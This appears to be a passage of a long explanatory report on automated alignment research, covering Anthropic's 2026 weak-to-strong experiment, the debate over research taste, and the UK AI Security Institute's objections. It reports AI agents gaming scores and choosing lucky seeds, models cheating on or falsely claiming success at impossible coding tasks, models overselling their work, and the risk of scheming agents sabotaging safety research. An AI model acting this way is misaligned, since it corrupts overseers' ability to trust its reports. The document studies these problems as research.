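In the earlier example, where the teacher chose response A and had a true-positive rate of 0.7 and a false-positive rate of 0.4, a prior of 0.2 for A was low enough for the method to change the label to B. If the student is almost undecided and gives A a prior of 0.48, the calculation becomes

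posterior = (0.7 × 0.48) / (0.7 × 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.52) = 0.336 / 0.544 ≈ 0.62

and the teacher's label stands, even though the student slightly prefers B.

The student's margin is the difference between the logarithms of its two probabilities, and it shows how far the student was from changing the label. When the teacher chooses A, Bayes' rule adds ln(0.7/0.4), or about 0.56, to this margin. The method changes the label only if the total is negative, so the student's margin has to be below −0.56.

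| Student's prior for A | Margin | Posterior for A | Label after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −1.39 | 0.30 | B |
| 0.30 | −0.85 | 0.43 | B |
| 0.40 | −0.41 | 0.54 | A |
| 0.48 | −0.08 | 0.62 | A |

At a prior of 0.48, the student's preference for B is only a seventh as strong as it needs to be.

Since the student trains on the posterior itself, the method could help without changing any labels, by giving less weight to doubtful ones. With weak preferences, however, the posteriors vary little. Priors between 0.45 and 0.55 lead to posteriors between 0.59 and 0.68, so all the examples that this teacher labels A receive nearly the same value. The student then learns roughly what it would have learned from the teacher's labels alone, so one would expect a gain close to zero. The second round of training is unlikely to help, because by then the student has learned from labels almost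 identical to the teacher's and will tend to agree with them.

This also explains how relying on zero-shot predictions could do damage on coding but have almost no effect on Sonnet 4. The student's predictions make good labels worse when they are confident but wrong, and leave the labels unchanged when they are uncertain.

### Asking for a single letter

Wen and colleagues suspect that Sonnet 4's base model had useful preferences that they failed to elicit. They tried only one way of asking, a forced choice in which the model had to answer with the single token "A" or "B".

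*SCOPE* (2026), a paper on using language models as judges, describes a typical version. The researcher shows the model both responses and tells it to output only the label of the better one. The researcher then reads the model's raw scores for "A" and "B" as the next token, ignores every other token, and converts the two scores into probabilities.

This is quick, but a base model has only learned to continue text. Its probability for "A" depends partly on how often that letter follows similar text, and it answers without first comparing the responses in writing. A small margin can therefore still carry useful information about which response is better. If the response with the slightly higher probability were the better one 70% of the time, a well-calibrated prior would be 0.7 or 0.3, even where the model's own probability was 0.52 or 0.48. EM posterior could then use that information.

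Wen and colleagues mention two richer ways of asking that they had not tried. One is to let the model reason before it answers. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) describes a judge that does this. It writes out its thoughts about a response and then gives a probability of "Yes", which is used as the response's score. The other way is to use the probability of a longer continuation instead of a single letter.

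The best support for their suspicion comes from the 2025 work on unsupervised elicitation, which used the same base model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues had Sonnet 4's base model label 5,000 pairs of responses by which was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a chat assistant. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels. Another of Anthropic's reward models, used as the judge, scored it higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.

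The labelling started from the base model's zero-shot predictions, so those predictions must have contained a usable signal, at least on that data. Wen, Ankner and colleagues reported a similar result from an earlier experiment with a smaller model in *Unsupervised Elicitation*. They trained a reward model based on Claude 3 Haiku on Anthropic's production preference data without human labels, and it did better on a public benchmark than its human-supervised counterpart.

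Some evidence also suggests that better questions would not have been enough. Wen, Ankner and colleagues found that most of their reward models scored close to chance on the benchmark's hard chat comparisons. The exception, a model based on Sonnet 4 and trained on 5,000 human labels, reached 66%. Sonnet 4 could therefore learn to make these comparisons from human labels, but the unsupervised method did not elicit that ability. If the data in the 2026 trial consisted mostly of close calls like these, the base model's weak preferences may have reflected real uncertainty. Canavan and colleagues argue that a good elicitation method should report low confidence on questions the model cannot answer decisively.

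### A method fitted to its surroundings

Wen and colleagues' more general explanation is that agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were developed on. EM posterior came out of a long search on one kind of data with one student, Qwen3-4B-Base. Any idea that needed clear zero-shot preferences could succeed there if that model happened to have them.

It may have had them for reasons that don't carry over. Wen, Ankner and colleagues mention that so much benchmark data has leaked into the training of Qwen models that even training on random rewards raises their scores. They do not link this to the chat datasets in the 2026 experiment, where the team took precautions against memorised text. Still, a model that has seen a lot of benchmark-like material may be unusually ready to answer a question with "A" or "B".

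Anthropic's August study supports the idea that methods found through a narrow search generalize poorly. Chen and colleagues found that methods developed against a single benchmark did not generalize, but methods developed against three to five at once also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chat test bed was slightly broader than a single benchmark because it drew on several datasets, but every question in it required the same kind of judgement.

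Canavan and colleagues added distracting features to maths solutions, such as extra punctuation or a character who agrees with one of the answers. The methods they tested did worse when the distraction was prominent. In other tests, most methods picked up the most prominent feature even when they were prompted about another one. This evidence doesn't fit the Sonnet 4 trial very well, because a model that follows a distraction should strongly prefer the wrong responses, and Anthropic saw weak preferences.

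Poor elicitation and a method fitted to the setting it was developed in partly overlap as explanations. EM posterior needs a student that shows clear preferences when asked for a single letter. Qwen3-4B-Base apparently did and Sonnet 4's base model did not. One could say that the method depends on an accident of one small model, or that the team asked the larger model badly. The practical difference is whether a better way of asking would fix the problem.

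### Size and room for improvement

Sonnet 4 is much more capable than the student in the search, and Wen and colleagues warn that ideas found on small models may not work on large ones. But one would expect greater size to help EM posterior. Their example of an idea that depends on scale uses the strong model's zero-shot abilities, and might fail on a small model. Unsupervised elicitation also improved with a stronger model in the 2025 study. With 5,000 unlabelled pairs, average accuracy on the reward model benchmark rose from 69% with Claude 3.5 Haiku to 79% with Sonnet 4.

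The August results also make model size a less likely explanation, because the methods that Chen and colleagues tested kept their benefits on models up to 4.7 times larger. A problem that appears only with a much larger increase in size is still possible. In the same study, agents that worked directly on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 brought its alignment score close to that of the released model, so automated research can improve a commercial model when the agents search on that model directly.

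There may also have been little room for improvement in the trial. Wen and colleagues report the improvement in points but not the accuracies of the weak teacher and the ceiling model, so the gap between them is unclear. Half a point would be 2.5% of a 20-point gap but 25% of a 2-point gap. EM posterior would also have had less to correct if the original labels were already good. With a teacher whose rates are 0.9 and 0.1, the method would overturn a label of A only if the student gave A a prior below 0.1.

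Errors in the test labels would shrink the measured gain further. If 20% of the labels were wrong at random, a true improvement of 1 point would appear as 0.6 points, because a correct answer to a wrongly labelled question counts as a mistake. Preference data often contains such errors because people disagree about which response is better. But limited room for improvement doesn't explain the weak preferences that Wen and colleagues observed, so it can be at most part of the explanation.

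### How to separate the explanations

The successful search and the failed trial used different models and different data, so comparing them cannot show which change mattered. Two further experiments would help. One would run EM posterior on Anthropic's production data with the Qwen models, and a failure there would suggest that the data was the problem. The other would run it on the original chat data with Sonnet 4, and a failure there would suggest that the problem was the model or the way the team questioned it.

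Repeating the trial with richer questions would test the elicitation explanation directly. Because a model can become more confident without becoming more accurate, the team would have to check both that the margins widened and, on a sample with trusted labels, that the preferred response was usually the better one. If the margins became wider and more accurate, and EM posterior then beat plain training, the original failure was mostly due to elicitation. If they became more accurate but EM posterior still brought no gain, the method itself would be in doubt.

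Testing models of several sizes from one family on the same data would show whether the benefit fades with scale. Anthropic could show how much room there was for improvement just by publishing the accuracies of the weak teacher and the ceiling.

On current evidence, poor elicitation is the most convincing explanation for the immediate failure. It matches what the team observed, and the 2025 study had already obtained useful preferences from the same base model in a different way. But the method's dependence on clear zero-shot preferences is still a weakness, and the agents had little reason to avoid it because they searched on only one small student.

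The trial shows that a high PGR on small models does not guarantee a gain on a commercial one, but it is only weak evidence of how often the agents' methods would transfer. Even if half of them worked on Sonnet 4, a team that picked one at random would have a 50% chance of picking one that failed. Estimating the success rate would require testing several methods, including the one that scored 0.97.

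## What Anthropic concluded in April 2026 and how others received it

Although EM posterior had brought no clear gain on Sonnet 4, Wen and colleagues concluded that automated research on outcome-gradable problems is "already practical". They argue that because there are more promising ideas than researchers, working on well-specified problems takes researchers away from the vaguer, riskier ideas that most need human judgement. Agents could take over the well-specified problems and also study questions that take researchers a lot of effort to answer, such as how well a method would perform with a given amount of computing power, or which details of its implementation matter.

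Anthropic wrote that the result is "certainly not a sign" that frontier models are general-purpose alignment scientists, because the team had deliberately picked a problem unusually well suited to automation. The company considers human oversight essential because the agents tried to game even this problem.

Within those limits, the conclusion is reasonable. The agents did everything from proposing ideas to analysing results, at a cost many research groups could afford. But they needed a good test, and two of the team's three test beds proved unsuitable for the search.

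Wen and colleagues also suggest that thousands of agents working in parallel could, in principle, compress months of human research into hours. This would work only for experiments that do not depend on one another. In April each agent was active for about 89 hours, long enough for 44 two-hour training runs in a row, each informed by the last. If the same total of 800 hours were split among 800 agents, each would have one hour, too little to finish one run.

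### Many experiments in place of good taste

A common objection to AARs is that models lack research taste, an intuitive sense of which ideas will work. Anthropic replies that volume might make up for it, since agents that run many cheap experiments could "brute force" their way to the same findings. Wen and colleagues go further and call it debatable whether research needs taste or just diversity, if taste is judged only by how well the chosen directions turn out. They point out that estimating the probability that each label is correct, the idea behind EM posterior, sounds elegant but might do worse than training a model on its own predictions.

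The August study gives less support to diversity than to volume. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* found no correlation between how broadly the agents explored and how well they scored.

Trying more ideas can make up for a lack of taste when experiments are cheap. Suppose one idea in ten works for a researcher with good taste, and one in a hundred for an agent without it. If each idea works with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The researcher has a 65% chance of success after 10 ideas, and the agent needs about 105 to match that. At two hours per idea and $22 per agent-hour, the agent's attempts would cost about $4,600, roughly what Anthropic would pay an outside researcher for four days. If each idea needed a $100,000 training run, the agent's 95 extra attempts would cost $9.5 million. Taste is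 therefore worth most when experiments are expensive, as they are in most work on the largest models.

The calculation also assumes that people can recognise a success. Suppose a test passes every good idea but also 5% of the bad ones:

| | Good taste, 100 ideas | No taste, 1,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Good ideas that pass | 10 | 10 |
| Bad ideas that pass | 4.5 | 49.5 |
| Share of passing ideas that are good | 69% | 17% |

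Both searches find ten good ideas, but the larger one also returns about fifty bad ones. The test would have to pass only 0.5% of bad ideas to bring the share of good ideas back to about two-thirds. Replacing taste with a larger number of ideas therefore requires much more reliable tests.

This supports Anthropic's other main conclusion, that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from generating ideas to evaluating them. Wen and colleagues describe the task as finding data, models and measures that agents can optimize against without overfitting. The hacks that none of the researchers predicted suggest that this is hard.

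Repeating a test helps catch bad methods that passed by chance. If two tests each passed 5% of bad methods and made independent errors, only 0.25% would pass both. But the agents' shortcuts on maths and coding also worked on the out-of-distribution questions, so passing a second test with the same flaw was little evidence that a method was good. Anthropic therefore wants people to inspect the methods as well as the scores, which takes more human time as the agents produce more methods that pass.

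### How much work would be left for people?

In January 2026, three months before the experiment, Leike set out an optimistic view of automated research in his essay *Alignment is not solved*. He argues that alignment, though unsolved, looks increasingly solvable. His main evidence comes from automated audits, in which one AI puts another in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and a third judges how the second behaves. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better aligned than Anthropic's models from four months earlier, and Opus 4.5 was better still. Fairly simple additions to the training data had almost eliminated some kinds of misbehaviour.

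Leike warns that this is alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. But he holds, as he did in 2022, that people only have to align a model good enough to take over the research. He expects such a model to come from many small improvements to existing ones.

He accepts that alignment research is a hard, fuzzy task, but lists several parts that can already be scored. Researchers can measure weak-to-strong methods with PGR and the behaviour of commercial models with audits. Elsewhere, they could write a detailed marking scheme, let agents optimise for it, and tighten it whenever the agents exploit a weakness. For example, a team that filters training data could measure how much misbehaviour falls per document removed.

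Leike adds that decisions based on taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's research time, so automating the engineering alone would multiply what people can do. If people still did a share *s* of the work at their old speed and agents did the rest instantly, research would be 1/*s* times as fast, or ten times as fast if people did a tenth of the work.

Gains from the tools available at the end of 2025 were much smaller. In an informal poll that Leike mentions, alignment managers were willing to give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If that was the most they would give up, the tools let each person do about 11–33% more work.

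Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, a response to this kind of optimism, quotes Leike's own warning that a solvable problem still has to be solved. It also quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who thinks that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7%. Greenblatt views current models less favourably than Leike does, and wrote in his April Redwood post that AI systems often oversell their work, mostly on large and difficult tasks. They could both be right, since a model can behave well in a staged crisis and still exaggerate its achievements, but exaggeration is the more immediate problem in a research assistant.

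David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, puts the bottleneck somewhere else. He expects AI to automate a task quickly if it is well specified, has cheap checks and fast feedback, resembles plenty of training data and draws on few fields at once. On this basis he divides research into four categories:

| Kind of work | Example | Africa's forecast in March 2026 |
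|---|---|---|
| Specified technical execution | Running a known test on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6–12 months |
| Open-ended work within a field | Designing a new test for flattery | Progress varies with how easily people can check the work |
| Formalization | Defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to test for it | About twice as fast with AI help, but no leap within 18 months |
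| Strategic judgement | Deciding which research directions matter | Probably the last to be automated |

Africa argues that the main obstacle for most research agendas is formalization, which means turning a vague worry into a precise question. In three of the five agendas he considered, the researchers explicitly said they had not found the right precise questions. AI can propose twenty ways to define a problem, but someone still has to judge which one captures the original worry. He therefore recommends that funders stop paying people to run experiments and instead invest in researchers with good judgement.

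He knows of no good benchmark for formalization and calls the quantitative evidence on it "thin". He also names developments that could prove him wrong, including better ways to check claims about alignment and a sudden improvement in general reasoning.

The April experiment fits his categories well. The agents did open-ended work within a field, and did it better than he might have predicted given the problem's difficulty. But Burns and colleagues had already formalized the problem in 2023, when they turned the worry about supervising superhuman AI into a task with two models and a score. Even the agents without starting directions only chose methods for a problem that people had defined.

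Leike and Africa disagree less than it seems. A step that takes a tenth of a researcher's time can still delay everything else, and once agents do the other nine-tenths, that step takes up all of the researcher's time. Their real disagreement is about how much alignment research already has a usable score. Leike's examples show the share is substantial, but Africa is right that faster experiments do little to help a team that has not worked out what to measure.

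### From crisp to fuzzy tasks

Leike wrote on X that most alignment research "is not very crisp and requires research taste when evaluating". He gave this as the reason for having the agents work on scalable oversight, since a better weak-to-strong method could help people train agents for fuzzier work.

For this to work, the method would have to generalize much further than any the team tested. The method that transferred best worked on maths and coding as well as chat, but only with the same small student, and the team could use the right answers to retune its settings. A research plan has no answer key, so the method would have to work with settings chosen on other tasks. The student would also have to be about as capable as the research agents. The trial on Sonnet 4 was the only step in that direction, and it produced no clear gain.

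The teacher would also change from a small model to people. In the 2023 experiment, students lost nearly all their gains when the teacher's judgements were easy to imitate. A frontier model has probably been trained on enough peer reviews to predict what a reviewer will like, so training it on reviewers' judgements could teach it to write plans that reviewers like rather than plans that lead to good research.

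Leike gives another reason for doubt in his essay, where he reports that scalable oversight research at Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite focusing on them for much of 2025. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks with available labels do not benefit from reasoning, so techniques that rely on reasoning cannot help with them. If he is right, researchers may learn little about other fuzzy tasks from those failures, and they still lack good tasks for testing their methods.

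A further objection is that the April experiment did not really show weak supervision producing a strong model, because Claude Opus 4.6, which designed the methods, is far more capable than either Qwen model. Nobody will have a superhuman designer they already trust when they first need to supervise a superhuman model. This is a fair criticism of the experiment as a trial run for supervising superhuman models, but it matters less for the methods themselves, which need only the teacher and the student once someone has written them down. Researchers can test whether the methods work on a student as capable as Opus 4.6.

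The agents' records, which contain many ideas and the scores they received, could provide a modest first test of fuzzy judgement. Researchers could train a model on weak judgements about which of two ideas is more promising, then check its choices against the scores. Success would show only that the model can pick ideas for a crisp problem, but that is closer to research taste than marking maths solutions is. The test would not show how the model handles mistakes that no score reveals, the subject of *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026).

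### "Alien science"

Anthropic also warns that models' ideas could become much harder to verify, or corrupted in ways that people struggle to notice, and calls the possible result an "alien science". Wen and colleagues say this had not happened in April, when the agents' methods still relied on familiar signals such as consistency checks and the models' outputs. But they expect hard-to-verify ideas to appear eventually if researchers reward agents only for results.

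People sometimes use a drug whose mechanism is unknown because trials show that it works. That is reasonable when the trials resemble real use. Researchers cannot yet test an alignment method on a superhuman model, so they need some idea of why the method works to judge whether it will work on one.

Wen and colleagues propose legibility training as a remedy, which would reward agents for work that people can understand as well as for high scores. They do not say how to do it. One approach is a prover-verifier game, in which one model learns to write solutions that another can check. This can make solutions less accurate, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by leaving the solver model unchanged and training a separate translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easier to check. The rewritten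 solutions were more legible without a loss of accuracy, though the paper leaves studies with human readers to future work.

A translator for research would have to be faithful as well as clear. If it were rewarded only for convincing readers, it could learn to write a plausible but wrong account of how a method works. The August study guarded against this with a rule instead of training. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any results, and a monitor rejected the method if the code differed materially from the description.

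Even a faithful description of a method may not explain why it works. For example, anyone can follow the four signals in overlap density, but Wen and colleagues have not published how much each one contributes to the score. Removing one signal at a time would measure that, and people could require agents to run such tests without any new kind of training.

### The April coverage

Clark presented the experiment, with many caveats, as a very early sign that AI could automate AI research in general. He thinks the important question is when machines will be able to propose good research directions themselves. He expects this ability to lead beyond an economy of self-improving machines, perhaps to "an entire machine civilization". That prediction goes far beyond the experiment's evidence, which is one score on two small models.

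The Decoder was more sceptical. It reported in its headline that Claude had beaten human researchers "and then the results vanished in production", and in the article it called the agents' gaming a second red flag. The headline is too strong, since Anthropic had tried only one method on Sonnet 4. The article did include Anthropic's explanation that a better way of asking the model might have helped.

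Clark's emphasis on AI research in general raises a problem for Anthropic's hope that agents will help alignment keep pace with AI capabilities. The company says that alignment research, unlike capabilities research, often involves fuzzy problems. If agents could do 90% of the work in capabilities research but only 50% in alignment research, capabilities research could become up to ten times as fast and alignment research at most twice as fast, so alignment could fall further behind even as it sped up.

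## The UK AI Security Institute's objection, May 2026

Automated alignment research could fail by falling behind capabilities research. In May 2026, four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that it could also produce convincing but badly wrong evidence that a dangerous model is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, assumes throughout that no agent is scheming, which it defines as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. An agent that games a score, as Anthropic's did in April, need not be scheming in this sense.

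### What the research has to deliver

Bowkis and colleagues picture AI development as a series of agents. Agent N and human researchers work out how to align Agent N+1, which then joins the research on Agent N+2. Before each step, someone has to decide whether the new agent is safe enough to use, based on an overall safety assessment. This assessment is an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not scheming, given all the evidence. It could take the form of a detailed safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement.

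The assessment has to be calibrated, so that about 95% of the agents given a 95% chance of being safe are safe. It also has to show a low risk, since a calibrated 60% chance of being safe would not justify releasing an agent. And developers need to get every assessment right. If each of ten assessments had an independent 2% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming agent, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about 18%. An agent cleared by mistake could then sabotage the research on its successors.

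Bowkis and colleagues set aside sabotage and the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next agent. In the second case, the developers would know they had failed and could stop, whereas an undetected error would lead them to release the agent believing they had succeeded.

### Tasks that people judge badly

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't write down a rule for it. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers to these tasks does little to help, because reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Training an agent on their verdicts may pass the mistakes on, much as students in the 2023 experiment copied their teachers' systematic errors.

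One such task is choosing what to measure. Nobody can safely give a very capable model the chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so researchers have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, probes of a model's activations, or experiments on weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. They then have to judge how much a good result on the proxy reveals about the behaviour they care about. The other central task is combining many pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues also mention a third, deciding which lines of research deserve more resources.

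Scientists have often judged such questions badly and later corrected themselves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and Einstein's special relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. They could correct the mistake because they could test the idea and because being wrong for decades did no great harm.

Charlie Griffin, a colleague at the institute, had explained in April why alignment may lack this kind of correction. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, he describes a trade-off between safe and direct feedback. A company that wants an AI to make money can test it with a virtual trading account, then a real one, then let it run a business. The risk grows at each step, but the company can usually survive a failure and learn from it. Alignment researchers can't release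 a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and adjust the training. Their safe alternatives, such as rewarding research that looks good to human reviewers, may not match what they want.

Griffin treats it as an open question whether alignment has tasks with reasonably safe and direct feedback. The answer depends largely on how abruptly models change. Researchers can learn from failures while they are still small if each model is only a little more capable than the last, but a good record with earlier models is much less reassuring if a new one can do harmful things that none of them could.

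### Five studies and one blind spot

Combining evidence, one of the two central tasks, can go wrong even when every study is sound. Suppose five studies test for scheming, and each has a 20% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, all five miss it only 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). If they share one blind spot, all five miss it 20% of the time, and the last four studies add nothing to the first.

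To see the effect on a safety assessment, suppose the developers start with a 10% suspicion that the model is scheming, the studies never raise a false alarm, and all five find nothing. Bayes' rule then gives very different answers depending on how the studies are related:

| Relation between the five studies | Chance that all five miss scheming | Remaining chance that the model is scheming |
|---|---|---|
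| Independent | 0.03% | 1 in 28,000 |
| 5% chance that a shared assumption is wrong, otherwise independent | 5% | 1 in 180 |
| One shared blind spot | 20% | 1 in 46 |

In the middle row, each study still misses scheming 20% of the time and the studies are mostly independent, but the small chance of a mistake shared by all of them accounts for almost all of the remaining risk. A hundred more studies that made the same assumption would not bring the chance of a miss below 5%, so a huge amount of research by AI agents could add much less confidence than it seems to.

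Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how AI assistants get their character. People who know about the shared theory can allow for it, but they may not notice that ten agents with the same training have overlooked the same possibility. Checking the studies in pairs is not enough either. For example, three studies could have four equally likely outcomes: only the first misses a flaw, only the second does, only the third does, or all three do. Each study then misses the flaw half the time, and any two look independent, but all three miss it 25% of the time, twice as often as independent studies would.

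Developers could base the assessment on a few key papers, which would have simpler connections between them. But if an agent chose the papers, developers would have to trust its judgement about which ones matter. Researchers working on safety cases have proposed another option, a network of probabilities that shows which pieces of evidence depend on which. This makes known connections explicit but can't reveal unknown ones.

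Human science has some protection against shared blind spots because rival groups work independently and criticise each other. In a reply to a post by Leike, Pfau warned that a field run by one model, or by a few closely related ones, would lose much of this protection. Anthropic's undirected team showed a mild form of the problem when its nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 converged on the same few families of ideas. Having models from different companies check each other should help, though they are trained on much of the same text and often on similar human ratings.

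### Why AI errors may be harder to find

People make systematic errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect more trouble with AI research:

1. Training on human approval pushes agents to avoid errors that reviewers notice, so the errors that remain are mostly ones that reviewers miss.
2. Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. One might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under examination that it is taking a test.
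3. Agents that share weights, training methods and data produce research whose errors are more closely related.
4. Agents can produce so much research that its hidden connections become harder to trace.
5. A solution for superintelligence may depend on concepts or arguments that people cannot follow at all.

Training agents to win reviewers' approval can remove a warning sign without adding hidden errors. Suppose a piece of research has 100 errors, 80 of which reviewers would notice. If training removes 90% of those 80 and none of the other 20, reviewers will notice only 8 errors. Once they correct those, 20 remain, as many as without the training. But reviewers may not distrust the rest of the work after finding 8 mistakes, as they would after finding 80. The number of hidden errors rises only if training also rewards agents for persuasive but wrong arguments.

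That worry is realistic. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research explains in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* that reinforcement learning can make a model less likely to point out problems in its own work, because doing so lowers its reward. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

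These figures show that models produce misleading work when a task is too hard for them, but the developers caught and counted these cases, so the figures are not evidence that people will fail to notice such work. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. They argue that this will change but have no direct measurement to support the forecast. They propose an experiment to measure it, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

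### The April experiment as early automation

Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's April experiment as an example of early automation, when agents do fairly open-ended research but people still make the most important fuzzy judgements. People had chosen PGR as the score, and Anthropic's researchers decided what counted as cheating and what the results meant. At a later stage, agents would themselves come up with research problems like weak-to-strong supervision and scores like PGR. A hidden flaw in such a score would affect all the research that used it.

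The objection therefore does not dispute the main April result. Agents can still be very good at raising a score that people have chosen, and useful for that reason. The objection concerns the step from a high score to a conclusion about the safety of a more capable model. The trial on Sonnet 4 tested part of that step, and although the result was disappointing, Anthropic lost only some time and computing power. Nobody could run a trial with so little at risk for a method that has to keep a superintelligence from scheming.

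Fuzzy judgements are also hard to reserve for humans, because so many of them are part of ordinary technical work. Pfau points out that an agent writing code has to decide how to organise it, which results to plot and which patterns are interesting enough to report. Leike had estimated that decisions based on taste take up very little of his team's research time, but these small choices would hardly appear in such an estimate, and checking them all would be impractical. Pfau expects the choices to get worse as agents move beyond what people can do, because there will be fewer human examples of good work to learn from and training will depend more on people's preferences.

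A reliable final score reduces this problem, since most careless choices lower it. In April, the agents were scored on PGR, so they had good reason to write working code and read their logs properly. But PGR did not protect against choices that raised the score for the wrong reasons, such as keeping the student with the luckiest seed.

### Two ways to train better judgement

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to do hard-to-supervise tasks reliably before anyone depends on them, because developers may not get a second chance. They consider two ways to do this and find open problems with both.

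One is to train agents on a related task that people can check, and rely on the skill carrying over. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it could then design good new ones. But if people can't judge the new tests, they can't tell whether the skill has carried over. And if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent has learned to predict a bad measure. Anthropic's hope of using weak-to-strong methods to train agents for fuzzy research faces the same difficulty.

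Models already write well, and writing is a fuzzy task. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people are reasonably good judges of writing, so this success shows little about tasks that people judge badly. Irving also distrusts generalization for practical reasons. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalled that a DeepMind chatbot called Sparrow had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions, but readily wrote racist poems when the team also trained it to write poetry. Sparrow was much weaker than today's models, and Irving accepts that generalization may improve with capability, but he thinks developers rely on it too heavily.

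The other approach is to improve scalable oversight, usually by splitting a hard question into easier ones that people can judge. In a debate, for instance, two AIs argue about a claim until their disagreement comes down to a single point, which a person decides. This helps if the smaller questions are easier, but some may still be fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next agent.

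Combining the answers is a further problem. Debate works most naturally for a chain of deductions, where the conclusion holds if every step does, but a safety assessment combines probabilities. Suppose it depends on five claims, each of which people correctly judge to be 90% likely. The chance that all five are true is 59% if they are independent, 90% if they are always all true or all false, and 50% if no two can be false at once. Even perfect answers to the five smaller questions therefore don't settle the main one, and Bowkis and colleagues know of no oversight method that handles this satisfactorily.

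Irving told 80,000 Hours about another obstacle, which Beth Barnes found at OpenAI in experiments with human debaters. The debaters argued about physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the mistake in it. The honest debater might suspect a flaw but could not point to one, so the judge had no good reason to reject the argument. Irving says there is still no good solution, and he expects other forms of scalable oversight to have the same problem.

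Researchers can study many of these questions now using tasks with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, as in sandwiching, and finished research projects too recent for a model to have read about. They also propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. The agent's score would depend on how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone. People would have less to read and fewer connections to trace, but the condensed version could preserve a mistake that runs through all the original work.

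### How much experiments can help

Carlsmith, who proposed automating experimental work first, is more hopeful about evaluation because he thinks much alignment research is experimental. Agents could, for example, train a model on problems of difficulty 1, check its answers at difficulty 2, and use the result to predict how it will do at difficulty 3, where nobody can check its answers.

This could reveal a lot about how skills carry over, but a model that has learned to give answers that look right to people may do as well at the first two levels as one that gives right answers. Their performance would differ only at the third. To detect the difference, researchers would need problems that look uncheckable to the people training the model but have answers that someone else knows. Bowkis and colleagues propose the same kind of test, so in practice the two positions lead to much of the same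 research. They differ mainly in how much confidence the results could justify.

Commercial incentives also give reason for hope, because research is hard to judge in every field. A drug company can't wait years for clinical trials each time it gives feedback to an AI agent doing research, so it has to rely on early, imperfect signs of quality. AI companies that want to sell agents for such work must find ways to teach good judgement from those signs, and alignment research could use the same methods. Even capabilities research needs judgement about which benchmarks are worth improving.

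Carlsmith takes some comfort from this but sees limits to it. Evaluation mistakes in other fields may do less harm, and the methods may arrive too late, after AI has already started to accelerate its own development. A drug company also eventually learns whether its agents' judgement was good, by seeing whether the drug works in patients. Griffin describes the equivalent test for the alignment of a superintelligence as unsafe.

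### Slowing down or automating anyway

Even if Bowkis and colleagues are right, automation could still be better than the alternatives. Greenblatt told Transformer that "if progress speeds up, you don't have better options". Human researchers may be easier to check, but that helps little if AI-driven capabilities research moves much faster than they can.

Irving thinks progress should not speed up. When 80,000 Hours asked him when to slow down AI development, he replied "now", and added that a careful analysis would probably put the right time in the past. He would rather have time to work on safety than stronger models soon, and expects existing models to bring large economic benefits for years. A slowdown could also make safer training more practical. Irving thinks the methods that work may be two to ten times slower than the ones that don't, and companies in a close race are unlikely to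 accept that delay. He thinks agreement among fewer than ten people, including company heads and national leaders, could be enough to bring about a slowdown, but is unsure whether it is politically achievable.

He is preparing for the possibility that it isn't. In June 2026 Irving, Pfau and others announced Resolution, a nonprofit first called Sequent, which invests heavily in automated alignment research. It combines experiments with mathematical theory, partly because proofs provide a second way to check agents' work. An agent can prove a theorem that rests on a bad definition, or run a good experiment on the wrong question, but a mistake is less likely to survive both checks. The founders cite the concerns raised in the May paper and say they are "not confident that automation will work in time", even if the agents don't scheme.

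Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, welcomed the new organisation and agreed that developers need better alignment techniques before they can be confident about self-improving AI. Resolution's later post, *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, describes two acceptable outcomes for the money: progress towards alignment that people can trust more, or evidence of the obstacles to it.

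## Anthropic's second experiment, August 2026

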